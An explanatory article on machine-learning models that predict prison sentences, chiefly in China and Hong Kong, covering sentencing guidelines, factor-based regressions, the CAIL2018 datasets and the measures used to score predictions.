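# Predicting prison sentences with machine learning: the models, their accuracy and their limits

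## What does a sentencing prediction predict, and from what?

Sentencing prediction means estimating, usually with a computer program, the prison term that a court will impose in a criminal case. The program takes the case facts, meaning the written account of the crime in a judgment or an indictment, and outputs a number of months or a band such as one to two years. The task is part of legal judgment prediction, a wider field that also includes predicting the law article (the provision of the criminal code that applies) and the charge (the named offence).

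*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 31 datasets in six languages, and those that record prison terms are mainly Chinese. This is partly because a rule of late 2013 required Chinese courts at every level to publish their judgments online, with exceptions such as cases involving juveniles or state secrets. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a searchable collection of 10.7 million criminal judgments. It reports that programs now predict the law article and the charge very well, but that no existing method predicts the prison term satisfactorily.

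### How a court gets from facts to a term

A court must decide the charge before it can decide the punishment. The charge determines which law article applies, and the article sets a statutory range, the lowest and highest punishment the legislature allows. These ranges can be very wide. In China, ordinary robbery carries three to ten years in prison, and aggravated robbery carries anything from ten years to the death penalty.

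Many countries therefore give judges a sentencing guideline, an official document with starting points, ranges and adjustments. *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China* (Roberts and Pei, 2016) describes the national guidelines that Chinese courts began to apply in 2014, which divide sentencing into three steps. First, the judge picks a starting point inside the statutory range, based only on the facts that make up the offence. Second, the judge raises the starting point for facts such as a larger sum, more counts or worse consequences, which gives the base sentence. Third, the judge adjusts the base sentence for sentencing factors, which are facts that raise or lower the sentence, such as a prior record or a confession. The result is the declared sentence, which the court announces.

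China, unusually, attaches percentages to these factors, whereas the guidelines in England and Wales mostly list them and leave their weight to the judge. Under the 2014 Chinese text, a confession takes up to 20% off the base sentence, compensating a victim who then forgives the offender takes off up to 40%, and a repeat offence adds 10% to 40%. These figures are only ceilings or ranges, and after applying them the judge may move the result by a further 20% in either direction to fit the case as a whole. Caixin's *China Toughens Sentencing Guidelines for Child Sex Abusers* (2021) reported that the top court and the top prosecution office jointly issued a new version for 23 common crimes in 2021. It took effect on 1 July, according to 罗 (2021), writing for Xinhua.

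### A fraud in Hunan

In September 2021 a man named Deng, who urgently needed money, falsely claimed to have more than a thousand tons of timber for sale in Hunan Province. A buyer named Shi paid him a deposit of RMB 50,000. Police arrested Deng in December. He confessed and compensated Shi, who forgave him, and the court sentenced him to three years. Chen and colleagues use the case to demonstrate a model that looks up legal sources as it reasons, and they give enough detail to trace the prison term through each step.

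The charge is fraud under Article 266 of the Criminal Law, which has three sentencing ranges: up to three years where the amount is "large", three to ten years where it is "huge", and ten years to life where it is "especially huge" (张 and 阚, 2016, *三部门:电信网络诈骗价值3000元以上可判刑*). The article doesn't define these amounts. For fraud by telephone or internet, a 2016 document set the national thresholds at RMB 3,000, 30,000 and 500,000. Until then, the top court had let local courts set their own thresholds within a band because the economy develops unevenly across regions, an official told China Daily (2016). Deng's court applied Hunan's rules, under which RMB 50,000 is "huge". In a province with a higher threshold, the same fraud would have put him in the lower range. One of the programs that Chen and colleagues tested used statutes and earlier cases but missed the Hunan rule, and it suggested one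 to two years.

So Deng faces three to ten years. Suppose the judge sets the base sentence at 42 months (the real figure is unknown). Hunan's guideline, like the national one, allows a reduction of up to 40% if the defendant pays compensation and is forgiven. The full reduction would shorten the term to about 25 months, before any reduction for the confession.

The law stops the reductions at 36 months. The National People's Congress's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) distinguishes a "lighter" punishment, which must stay inside the statutory range, from a "mitigated" one, which goes below it. An ordinary confession after arrest earns only the lighter kind. The guidelines treat forgiveness as a reason for leniency, but it does not allow a sentence below the range either. In Deng's case, the court could have gone below three years only with the approval of the Supreme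 People's Court. If he had gone to the police and confessed before they came for him, he would have counted as having surrendered voluntarily, and Article 67 would have let the court go below three years.

Rules determine much of this. Anyone with the right documents can look up the article, the Hunan threshold, the range, the maximum for each discount and the floor. Other parts require judgment. The court has to decide whether Deng meant to cheat Shi or was simply a trader whose deal fell through, choose a starting point between three and ten years, and decide how much of the possible 40% discount this repayment deserves. Chen and colleagues give theft as another example, where the court may have to decide whether the act was pickpocketing, which depends on whether the place was public and whether the victim was carrying the property.

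Deng's case is fairly easy to predict because many different calculations end at the floor. With the full 40% discount, any base sentence up to 60 months ends at 36. *JPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason through criminal judgments, includes an injury case with no such floor nearby. A man pushed another man, who broke his leg, and the offence carried up to three years. The model set the baseline at around one year, took off two months because the attacker had surrendered voluntarily, and answered 10 months. The 2014 guidelines allow up to 40% off for surrender, so even with that baseline, any sentence from about seven to twelve months would have followed the rules equally well.

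The thresholds also vary by country. The Supreme Court of Korea's *사기범죄 양형기준* (2022), the Korean guideline for fraud, uses the amount to select one of five brackets, each with a reduced, a basic and an aggravated range. Deng's RMB 50,000 is far below 100 million won, the top of the lowest bracket, where the basic range is six months to a year and a half. A program trained on Chinese sentences learns Chinese thresholds, which don't apply in Korea.

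### Learning from past cases

Most programs in this field use supervised learning, which means they learn from examples with known answers rather than starting from the rules. Each example is a past case, and the answer is the term the court imposed. During training, the program predicts a term from the case facts, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real term and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. This is repeated over tens of thousands of cases.

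A program can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers hold some back. Chen and colleagues split 82,138 Chinese cases 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They trained the program on about 65,700 cases, used about 8,200 to check progress and choose settings along the way, and tested the finished program on another 8,200 or so.

Roberts and Pei found that Chinese judgments usually compress the reasoning on conviction and sentence into one paragraph, name the aggravating and mitigating factors without stating their effect on the term, and leave out the starting point and the base sentence. A program trained on them is therefore given the facts and the final term and must infer how one leads to the other. It may learn that frauds like Deng's tend to get 36 months without learning the threshold or the minimum term that produced that result. Such a pattern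 works for prediction only as long as new cases resemble old ones.

A program can predict a sentence by classification or by regression. In classification, it chooses from a fixed list of bands. The usual Chinese list has ten, from "up to six months" through "six to nine months" to "more than ten years". In regression, it predicts the number of months. Bands are simple to score, but they can count a large error as correct and a small one as wrong. If a court gives 23 months and the program predicts 13, the prediction counts as correct because both terms fall in the band "one to two years". If the court gives 13 months and the program predicts 11, the prediction counts as wrong, though it missed by only two months. Chen and colleagues have their model write an exact term and then convert it to a band, so that they can compare the results with earlier work.

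Measuring the accuracy of exact sentence predictions requires deciding how large an error to allow. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025), a study of intentional-injury cases, counts a prediction as correct if it is within 20% of the actual term or two months, whichever is larger. For a three-year sentence, that allows an error of about seven months either way. The 20% comes from the guidelines and the two months from interviews with judges, so the margin is meant to match the discretion judges have.

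The program predicts only the length of a fixed prison term for a single charge. Chen and colleagues, following earlier work, removed cases that ended in death, life imprisonment or no prison term, and cases with several charges or several law articles. The program does not predict whether the defendant will go to prison. Chinese courts can grant probation on terms of up to three years, so a defendant may serve a 36-month sentence in the community but not a 37-month one.

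### A forecast, a recommendation and a risk score

A forecast of a sentence is correct if the court imposes that term. A recommendation is a claim about the term the court ought to impose, so it can match the court's decision and still be a bad one. Roberts and Pei recount the case of Xu Ting, who took more than RMB 170,000 from a faulty cash machine in Guangdong in 2006. In 2007 a court sentenced him to life for stealing from a financial institution, which was within the law. After a public outcry, the courts cut the sentence to five years in 2008. A forecast of life would have been correct in 2007, but few people at the time thought he deserved it. People disagree about whether a forecast can ever justify a sentence.

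*Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether language models can calculate the offence level under the US federal sentencing guidelines. Judges combine this point score with the defendant's criminal history to find a range of months. The paper takes its correct answers from the sentencing memoranda that lawyers file before the hearing, using the government's where there was one. A program that scores well therefore reproduces a lawyer's proposal, which the judge may or may not have followed.

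A recidivism-risk score estimates the chance that a person will reoffend, whereas a sentencing prediction estimates what a court will do. The best-known tool for scoring this risk is COMPAS, a commercial American product that rates defendants on a scale from one to ten and does not predict a prison term. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence from a judge who had referred to the defendant's COMPAS score, but it held that such a score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long.

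### Who wants the prediction

Defendants have the most obvious use for a sentencing prediction. In 2018 China introduced a guilty-plea system in which suspects accept punishment in return for a quicker process or a lesser penalty, and a person weighing that offer would like to know what sentence a court would otherwise impose. Someone in Deng's position may mainly need to know whether the term will be three years or less, which is the limit for probation. Lawyers want the same estimate to advise clients. Cui and colleagues also point to people who have no lawyer and to lawyers with far too many cases, citing a figure of up to 50 cases a day for an attorney in Louisiana, which leaves one to five minutes to prepare each.

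Prosecutors also need to work out a sentence, because they suggest one to the court in guilty-plea cases. The China Services Info page *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas* describes a guideline that requires them to provide evidence for each penalty they propose and sets a procedure for changing the suggestion if the court disagrees. A judge could use a prediction to check whether a planned term is out of line with earlier ones.

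Appeal and review bodies look for mistakes in judgments. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests whether a program can do the same, using real judgments in which researchers have planted errors. In one example, the defendant had lent his bank account to an illegal fundraising scheme, and the researchers changed his term for money laundering from six months to four years and seven months. Most real mistakes would be subtler, and Chinese judgments leave out the arithmetic behind the sentence, so a reviewer has little to check.

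Researchers have wanted predictions for a different reason, to study how courts sentence. When Roberts and Pei wrote, nobody in China was collecting data on whether courts followed the guidelines. With a model of the usual sentence for a given set of facts, researchers can find which courts depart from it and by how much.

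## How well can a sentence be predicted from a list of sentencing factors?

Political scientists made the first attempts to predict court decisions by formula, using lists of facts. Someone reads each past case and records which facts on the list are present. A statistical method then gives each fact a weight, and the weights yield a prediction for a new case. Researchers first used this method to predict which side would win. Decades later they applied it to prison terms, and they were still refining it in 2025.

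### From Supreme Court rulings to prison terms

*Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (Kort, 1957) studied the US Supreme Court's "right to counsel" cases, which concerned whether a defendant should have had a lawyer. Kort picked out the facts that had influenced the Court in some of these cases, used a formula to give each fact a numerical value, and predicted the remaining cases from those values. He had only fourteen cases to work from, which can determine at most fourteen values. His formula needed at least a dozen more, so he was in effect guessing the rest.

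Ulmer (1963), in *Quantitative Analysis of Judicial Processes*, also related court decisions to the circumstances that came before them, and warned that any such prediction depends on time and place. Nagel (1965), in *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, followed up his earlier articles by comparing three statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. All three men were predicting outcomes. A formula for prison terms must estimate both the direction of each fact's effect and its size in months.

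Courts took a more modest approach with sentencing information systems, which make no predictions. New South Wales, in Australia, had a computerised one by the early 1990s. A judge enters the offence and its main features, sees the range of sentences that courts gave in similar cases, and decides where in that range the new case belongs. However, each extra feature shrinks the group of similar cases. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and many of them will have few past cases or none. A regression avoids this problem by assuming that a factor such as surrender has the same effect in every case, so it can estimate the effect from all the cases together.

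Researchers then began to automate the reading of Chinese-language judgments. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), a report on a Chinese prediction competition, mentions two early examples. Liu and Hsieh (2006) used phrases in the text to sort judgments by charge, and Lin and others (2012) also predicted prison sentences.

### Choosing, extracting and weighing the factors

In *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025) used 82 factors to predict sentences for intentional injury. They chose the factors by drawing on earlier research and had legal professionals check that they mattered. Most are yes-or-no entries. For example, "self-defence" is 1 if the court classified the act as self-defence and 0 otherwise.

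Next, people or software must identify the factors in the judgments. Jin and colleagues did this for 4,305 judgments by combining a search for fixed wording with a language model. When they checked a sample by hand, precision was 98%, meaning that nearly every factor the program marked was present. Precision doesn't measure how many factors the program missed.

The third step is to fit a model. A linear regression finds the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual terms. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the defendant surrendered, and predicts that a new case will get the average term of its group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

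The last step is to read off the weights. Suppose a regression on injury cases produced this formula (all the numbers are invented):

term in months = 10 + 6 × (extra victims) + 3 × (prior record) − 2 × (surrender) − 3 × (forgiveness)

A defendant who injured two people, surrendered, had no record and was not forgiven would get 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 months. Anyone can see how the 14 months were calculated and dispute any part of the calculation.

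If nearly every defendant who pays compensation is also forgiven, though, the regression can't separate the two effects, and its weights may split the discount between them almost arbitrarily. The formula also subtracts three months for forgiveness whether the term is ten months or eight years, whereas Chinese guidelines work in percentages.

### Drug trafficking in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's sentencing rules for drug trafficking are close to a formula. The Court of Appeal sets guidelines, or tariffs, that base the starting point on the type and weight of the drug. CLIC's *Trafficking in ketamine*, a page on a Hong Kong legal information site, lists nine to twelve years for 300 to 600 grams, and up to six months more for bringing up to 500 grams across the border.

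A hypothetical defendant carries 400 grams of ketamine into Hong Kong and pleads guilty. That amount is a third of the way through a band that runs from nine to twelve years, so the starting point is ten years. Bringing the drug across the border can add up to six months, for a total of 126 months at most. The usual one-third reduction for pleading guilty brings that down to 84 months, or seven years.

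Real sentences follow the same steps. The Standard's *High Court judge Wilson Chan declines to comment on early retirement* reported a term of 12 years and four months for 890 grams of cocaine at the airport, after an allowance for the border and a one-third reduction. The term before the reduction must therefore have been 18 and a half years.

In 2021 the University of Hong Kong (HKU) released a public predictor built around this structure for eight drugs. The user answers four questions, about the drugs and their weights, the plea, the aggravating factors and the mitigating factors. According to HKU (2021), the predictor then gives an estimated prison term, the effect of each factor on it, and links to relevant judgments.

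HKU's predictor for drug trafficking sentences uses two models. The first finds 82 facts in each past judgment, such as the drug, its weight and the aggravating factors, as HKU's *An AI-assisted sentencing predictor for the offence of trafficking in dangerous drugs* (2021) explains. The second combines rules supplied by lawyers with adjustments learned from the judgments. The rules cover the tariffs, the guilty-plea discount and the principles for cases with several drugs, according to HKU Bulletin's *Using AI to Predict Trafficking Sentences* (2021). A neural network then used around 3,000 judgments from 1998 to 2019 to estimate what each factor is worth in months. Because the tariff already sets about ten years for 400 grams of ketamine, the program only has to learn what the tariff leaves open, such as how much a court typically adds for crossing the border.

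The South China Morning Post reported in *Hong Kong drug offenders get clearer view of options* that the team put its accuracy at up to 90%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. The tariff also doesn't fully determine the sentence. It assumes that the offender is a mere courier, and CLIC explains that the starting point rises for anyone with a larger role. Judges don't always adopt the arithmetical starting point either. In *Judicial Disparity, Deviation, and Departures from Sentencing Guidelines*, Cheng, Ri and Pushkarna measure how far judges depart from it, and a list of case factors can't capture this difference between judges.

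### When the rules change

The Hong Kong researchers also showed that their predictors can help detect changes in the sentencing rules. If the rules stay the same, a model fitted to cases from one period should predict some sentences in the next period too high and others too low. If its predictions become consistently too high or consistently too low for one drug above a certain weight, the most likely explanation is that the courts have changed how they treat such cases.

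Hong Kong's Court of Appeal set the tariff for methamphetamine in 1991 and revised it in 2014, according to the law firm Boase Cohen & Collins. The HKU predictor's training judgments date from 1998 to 2019, so they include both versions. A model that ignored the dates would learn a blend of the two, which no court ever applied. In 2025 the court issued new guidelines in *HKSAR v Huang Ruifang*, a cocaine appeal, to make prison terms rise more smoothly with the quantity of the drug. These took effect at once, but the training judgments are too old to reflect them.

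Jin and colleagues handle changes in sentencing rules with an algorithm that goes through the cases in date order, adjusting the weights slightly after each one and carrying over part of the previous adjustment. If a revised guideline increases the sentence reduction for surrender, the weight on surrender gradually moves towards its new value as cases under the new rule come in. However, the model keeps using roughly the old value until it has seen enough new cases.

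### A formula with a neural network inside

*Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* builds the three steps of Chinese sentencing into the formula itself:

term = (starting point + additions for victims) × (primary factors) × (1 + other factors + remainder)

Each of the 13 primary factors, such as youth, attempt or a minor role in the crime, multiplies the sentence in turn. The 22 other factors, such as surrender, forgiveness and a prior record, are percentages that the model adds together before applying them. The model moves any result outside the statutory range to the nearest limit.

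In a serious injury case, again with invented weights, the starting point is 36 months, and a second seriously injured victim adds 18, making 54. The defendant's minor role takes off 20%, leaving 43.2. Surrender takes off 15%, a prior record adds 10% and the remainder adds 2%, a net reduction of 3%, so the prediction is about 42 months. If the victim had also forgiven him, for another 20% off, the formula would give about 33 months, which the model would raise to the statutory minimum of 36.

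The remainder stands for everything the guidelines don't mention. Earlier versions of the formula used the same remainder for every case. The hybrid model uses a small neural network to calculate a separate one for each case.

Training takes place in two stages. The first holds the remainder constant and fits the rest of the formula. To make this easier, the researchers multiply out the brackets, which turns the formula into one long sum. The sum has 565,248 weights, largely because the 13 primary factors can combine in 8,192 ways. A simple algorithm works through the cases once in date order, and the researchers then recover the few dozen meaningful weights. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the average gap between this algorithm's predictions and the best predictions the formula allows shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. The second stage adds the neural network and trains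 everything together over 30 passes through the data. A penalty applies if the network's average output strays from the constant found in the first stage, so that the network corrects the legal formula rather than replacing it.

The data are 87,588 judgments for minor injury and 9,228 for serious injury, all from 2019 to 2024. Four-fifths were used for training and the rest for testing.

| Model | Minor injury | Serious injury |
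|---|---|---|
| Legal formula with a constant remainder | 80.69% | 90.59% |
| Neural network limited to the statutory range | 85.66% | 94.38% |
| Hybrid, random initial weights | 86.46% | 93.29% |
| Hybrid, two-stage training | 86.66% | 95.25% |

These percentages are 100% minus the average error, not the share of predictions that were correct. A prediction inside the margin of 20% or two months counts as having no error, and one outside it counts at its full percentage error. A model that missed by 40% in a third of cases and stayed inside the margin in the rest would score about 87%.

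The hybrid beats the plain neural network by only about one point. The main benefit of the legal formula is that a reader can inspect most of the calculation. Some of the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences, because the researchers kept the best of ten random starts and describe no validation set for choosing it. For example, the 0.2 points that two-stage training gains on minor injuries could easily be luck.

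The serious cases score higher, although their terms are longer and more varied, probably in large part because of the statutory minimum. Jin and colleagues, who use a similar formula and a score with no margin, calculated the best result their model could reach with perfect knowledge of the weights: 83.61% for minor injuries and 95.13% for serious ones. In serious cases, the real terms varied around the formula with a standard deviation of about nine months, so the formula missed by about seven months on average. Even if every defendant had received the ten-year maximum, a miss of that size would limit the score to about 94%. The calculated limit can be higher only because the statutory range removes some of the variation, as the three-year floor did in Deng's fraud case.

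The fixed minimum also causes errors, because the hybrid model can never predict 30 months for a serious injury, even after a voluntary surrender.

Another doubt concerns "probation", one of the 22 other factors. It may mean that the defendant was already on probation when he committed the crime. But if it records the court's decision in the same case, it reveals the sentence. Probation is allowed only for terms of up to three years, and the shortest term for serious injury is three years, so a defendant given probation for serious injury must have a term of exactly 36 months.

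### Predicting probation

*Incorporating Legal Logic into Deep Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a court will grant probation in injury cases. Besides the three-year limit, Article 72 of the Criminal Law requires mild circumstances, remorse, no danger of reoffending and no significant harm to the community. None of these conditions is a simple fact, so the researchers broke them into 33 legal elements that a program can look for in a judgment. For example, compensation and forgiveness are evidence of remorse, while a criminal record, age and occupation bear on the danger of reoffending.

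One study predicted whether courts would grant probation, using 29,105 judgments from 2011 to 2021. Courts had granted it in 28.69% of them, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. A language model that read only the case facts reached 82.30%. Adding the sentencing factors as a row of ones and zeros raised this to 83.42%. Adding them instead as text, with an encyclopedia's explanation of each, raised it to 88.15%, presumably because a language model can make more use of a sentence about what forgiveness means in law than of a 1 in a column.

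Wang and colleagues also tried following the order of the law, with one model to decide whether the term would be three years or less and a second to decide on probation. The first was right 95.17% of the time and the second 72.88%, while a model trained on both tasks together reached 88.15% on probation. The researchers attribute the second model's lower accuracy to errors carried over from the first step. The comparison may exaggerate the gain from joint training, because the second model dealt only with cases that had passed the first step, whereas the joint model appears to have been scored on the whole test set, including long sentences, for which probation is never allowed.

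### Why narrow offences are easier

The HKU team chose drug trafficking because its guidelines are clear and Hong Kong has more judgments on it than on any other crime. Intentional injury in China also has clear guidelines and many judgments. The results look very different when a model covers many offences and the rules are looser. *Temporal Frictions and Judicial Outcomes* (2025) fitted a regression to sentences in Cook County, Illinois, from 2020 to 2024. The factors explained about 36% of the variation in severity, where 0% is no better than giving everyone the average sentence. The Chinese studies used different measures, so the figures can't be compared directly. The paper suggests that judicial discretion accounts for some of the unexplained variation.

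Sentencing guidelines help predict sentences only where judges use them. *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (2021), a Dutch study of high-tech crime, found that guidelines had a fairly small effect on sentence length because Dutch courts don't apply them universally. Earlier research on systems with stronger guidelines found that the guidelines explained much of the variation in sentences.

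The Dutch study also gives examples of what a list of factors misses. Human trafficking carries up to 30 years in the Netherlands, but a swingers' club employee received one day for failing to check a young visitor's age. Someone who threw 4.2 grams of MDMA over a prison wall got one week, for an offence with a maximum of six years. A model that has only the offence and the usual factors will predict a far longer sentence in the first case, because it has no column for failing to check an age. When a factor is missing from the list, its effect either becomes part of the unexplained variation or ends up in the weight of another factor that tends to occur with it. The second outcome is worse because the weight still looks meaningful. The neural remainder in the hybrid model doesn't solve this, because it also works from coded factors.

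Jin and colleagues take their factors from finished judgments, where the court has already decided questions such as whether the act was self-defence. A lawyer advising a client before trial has to guess the answers, so the model would be less accurate for the lawyer, even with a good list of factors.

Still, coded factors carry information that programs reading the text can easily miss. Zhong and colleagues report that competitors who used hand-written rules to extract details such as the amount of money and the defendant's age greatly improved their predictions of prison terms. But the 82 factors for intentional injury apply to only one crime, and the competition's data covered 202 charges. Someone would have to draw up and check a separate list for most of those charges, and that labour is a large part of why researchers turned to models that read the case facts directly.

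## What are the text-based models trained on, and how are they scored?

Models that read the case facts directly need a great many past cases. Since 2018, most researchers have taken them from CAIL2018, a public collection built for a competition called the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Its builders came from Chinese universities, the Supreme People's Court and elsewhere.

### Where the cases come from

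Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built the *CAIL2018* collection from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the top court's website, keeping only the judgments. The input is the case facts from each judgment. The answers are the law articles, the charges and the prison term, which they extracted by searching for fixed wording. They dropped every case with more than one defendant, along with law articles and charges that occurred fewer than 30 times, such as the charge of insulting the national flag. That left 2,676,075 cases, 183 law articles and 202 charges.

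They also left out the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law because these don't belong to any particular charge. The omitted articles include Article 67 on surrender and Article 72 on probation. The answers therefore record that a defendant committed fraud under Article 266, but not that the court applied the article on surrender, which may have shortened the term.

The ten most common of the 202 charges cover 79.0% of the cases, while the ten rarest cover 0.12%, or roughly 320 cases per charge. A model can therefore do well overall while learning almost nothing about most charges.

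COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a review by a European research project on law and computing, points out that the dataset gives no dates. A model trained on it can't account for changes in the law, which were a real problem for the Hong Kong drug predictors. The review also objects to the word "prediction", since every case in the dataset has already been decided.

Xiao and colleagues trained their models on 1,710,856 cases chosen at random and tested them on the other 965,219, so both sets could include old and new cases. The competition's final round was closer to forecasting. Zhong and colleagues report that the organisers tested the models on 35,922 newly published judgments, which they collected after the contestants had settled on their models.

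### What later studies take out

Most later studies use only part of CAIL2018. In *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018) removed cases with several charges and kept only charges and articles that occurred more than 100 times, which left 113,536 cases from the competition data. In *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used 82,138 cases with only 42 charges. Chen and colleagues followed the same procedure in their 2026 comparison, which leaves only fixed prison terms for a single charge.

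These filters make the test easier than a court's work. At the outset, neither a court nor a lawyer with a new client knows that the case will end in a fixed prison term for one charge. The researchers can select such cases only because they have already seen the judgments.

The removed cases are also common. Cui and colleagues describe one Chinese collection in which about 30% of cases had several defendants. Estimates of the share of cases with several charges range from 3.56% in one collection to 22% of the 238,749 cases in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019). In one case from that paper, a man got into a fight in a bar and later bit a police officer, and the court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

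A model for single charges never has to combine two terms. For several charges, Chen, Cai and colleagues take the average of the longest term and the sum of all the terms, up to a limit of 240 months. For the man in the bar, the longest term is 12 months and the sum is 24, so this rule gives 18 months.

Other tests change the task. *LawBench* (2023), a set of legal exercises for language models, uses 500 CAIL2018 cases for prison terms and gives the model the law article and the charge, so mistakes in predicting those can't affect the predicted term. *LegalEvolver* (2026) makes the test harder by sampling 1,000 CAIL2018 cases evenly across charges, so that common offences don't dominate, and adding 2,000 cases with several defendants.

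Wu and colleagues also built a second test set, CJO22, because they worried that the CAIL2018 judgments might be in the language models' training data. The models they used were trained on text up to September 2021, so they collected 1,698 cases from after 2022. The training data of a language model trained in 2025 may well include the CJO22 judgments too.

Most collections outside China don't record the length of prison sentences. Cui and colleagues list 85,268 Swiss cases and 34,816 Indian ones for predicting whether the court grants a request, and 1,207 Thai criminal judgments for finding the law that applies. *Computational Law* (2025), a review of legal datasets, describes LBox Open, a Korean collection of 147,000 cases that covers judgment prediction among other tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) cites work in which language models extracted sentencing details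 from Korean judgments after very little training, which could make collections with prison terms much easier to build.

### Scoring a band

Where a model chooses from a list of bands, the simplest measure is interval accuracy:

interval accuracy = cases placed in the correct band ÷ all cases

Accuracy favours models that mostly predict the common sentence bands. If 90 of 100 defendants got a short term and 10 got a long one, a program that always answers "short" is 90% accurate, although it is wrong about everyone with a long sentence.

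Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each band separately:

precision = correct predictions of the band ÷ all predictions of the band

recall = correct predictions of the band ÷ all cases that belong in the band

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = the average of F1 over all the bands

For the short band, the program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.95. For the long band, its F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is therefore about 0.47.

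The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Xiao and colleagues compared a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns to recognise informative short phrases, with an older method that weighs individual words. The CNN put 78.2% of prison terms in the correct band, and the older method 75.4%. But the older method's recall, averaged over the bands, was 46.1% compared with the CNN's 36.1%, so it was better at finding the rarer sentence lengths.

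"Accuracy" has more than one meaning. Cui and colleagues' survey gives a formula that also counts every band the model correctly rejected. With ten bands, a model that was wrong in every case would still score 80%, because each wrong answer rejects eight of the nine wrong bands, so published accuracies of 30% or 40% can't come from this formula. In *LegalGraphRAG* (2026), accuracy for prison terms means predicting the exact term, which is much harder than predicting the band.

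### Scoring a number of months

The most direct way to score a model that predicts a sentence in months is the mean absolute error, the average number of months by which its predictions miss the actual sentence. A three-month error counts the same whether the actual sentence was six months or ten years.

Chen, Cai and colleagues count the share of predictions within a percentage of the real term. With a margin of 20%, a prediction is correct if

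0.8 × real term ≤ predicted term ≤ 1.2 × real term

For a real term of 12 months, a 20% margin accepts predictions of 10 to 14 months. For a term of three months it accepts only three, since two and four are both more than 20% away. The hybrid model for injury cases avoided this problem by always allowing an error of at least two months.

R-squared, the measure behind the 36% figure for Cook County, compares the model with a program that gives everyone the average sentence:

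R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each real term and the average term)

A perfect model has an R-squared of 1. The measure squares each error, so a miss of 24 months counts 64 times as much as a miss of three. A few badly predicted long sentences can therefore outweigh hundreds of good predictions for short ones. R-squared also depends on the mix of cases. If a test contains both petty thefts and murders, a model can score well just by separating the two.

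### The S score

The 2018 competition used its own measure, the S score. It first calculates the distance between the two terms on a logarithmic scale:

d = |ln(real term + 1) − ln(predicted term + 1)|

The logarithm turns differences into ratios, and adding 1 allows for terms of zero. A prediction scores 1.0 if d is at most 0.2, 0.8 if d is at most 0.4, and so on in steps of 0.2, down to 0 if d is above 1. The S score is the average over all cases, usually multiplied by 100.

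If the real term is 12 months and the model predicts 9, the logarithms of 13 and 10 are 2.565 and 2.303, so d is 0.262 and the prediction scores 0.8. If the real term is 120 months and the model predicts 100, the logarithms of 121 and 101 are 4.796 and 4.615, so d is 0.181 and the prediction scores 1.0.

| Real term (months) | Predicted | Error | Within 20%? | d | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
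| 12 | 9 | 3 | No | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | Yes | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 24 | 12 | No | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | No | 1.01 | 0 |

The S score measures how close a prediction is to the actual sentence in proportional terms. This makes some sense, because Chinese sentencing guidelines also work in percentages and an extra year matters more to someone facing one year than to someone facing ten. But for a ten-year sentence, any prediction from 99 to 146 months earns full points, a range of almost four years.

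The score also gives high marks to mediocre predictions. A program that predicted 24 months for every 36-month sentence would score 80 on those cases, above the 78.22 that Zhong and colleagues report for the best competition entry on prison terms. Yet none of its predictions would be within 20% of the real term or in the correct band. The score also doesn't distinguish harsh errors from lenient ones. A prediction of 37 months for a 36-month sentence earns full points, although only the shorter term allows probation.

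Chen, Cai and colleagues scored the same predictions in several ways, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. Their model, which filters the text for the parts relevant to each charge, had an S score of 75.74 on total prison terms. Only 40.43% of its predictions were within 20% of the real term, 19.32% were within 10%, and 8.64% were exactly right. Its S score was 8.5 points higher than a plain CNN's, but its share of exactly right predictions was only 0.23 percentage points higher.

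The formula is also ambiguous because Zhong and colleagues write "log" without giving a base. The worked example needs the natural logarithm, since with base 10 its prediction of 9 months for a 12-month sentence would earn full points. A researcher who used base 10 by mistake would get much higher scores from the same predictions.

### One network, many scores

The CNN is useful for comparing studies because many researchers include it as a baseline, a simple model for judging new ones. Its accuracy on prison terms ranges from 28.8% to 78.2% in the four papers below.

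| Study | Cases | Bands | Left out | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,676,075 | Not stated | Several defendants, rare charges | 78.2% |
| Zhong, Guo and colleagues, court website | 1,007,744 | 11 | Also several charges | 57.4% |
| Zhong, Guo and colleagues, Peking University database | 175,744 | 11 | Also several charges | 57.6% |
| Zhong, Guo and colleagues, competition data | 113,536 | 11 | Also several charges | 28.8% |
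| Wu and colleagues | 82,138 | 10 | Also life, death and zero terms | 34.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 82,138 | 10 | Also life, death and zero terms | 39.4% |

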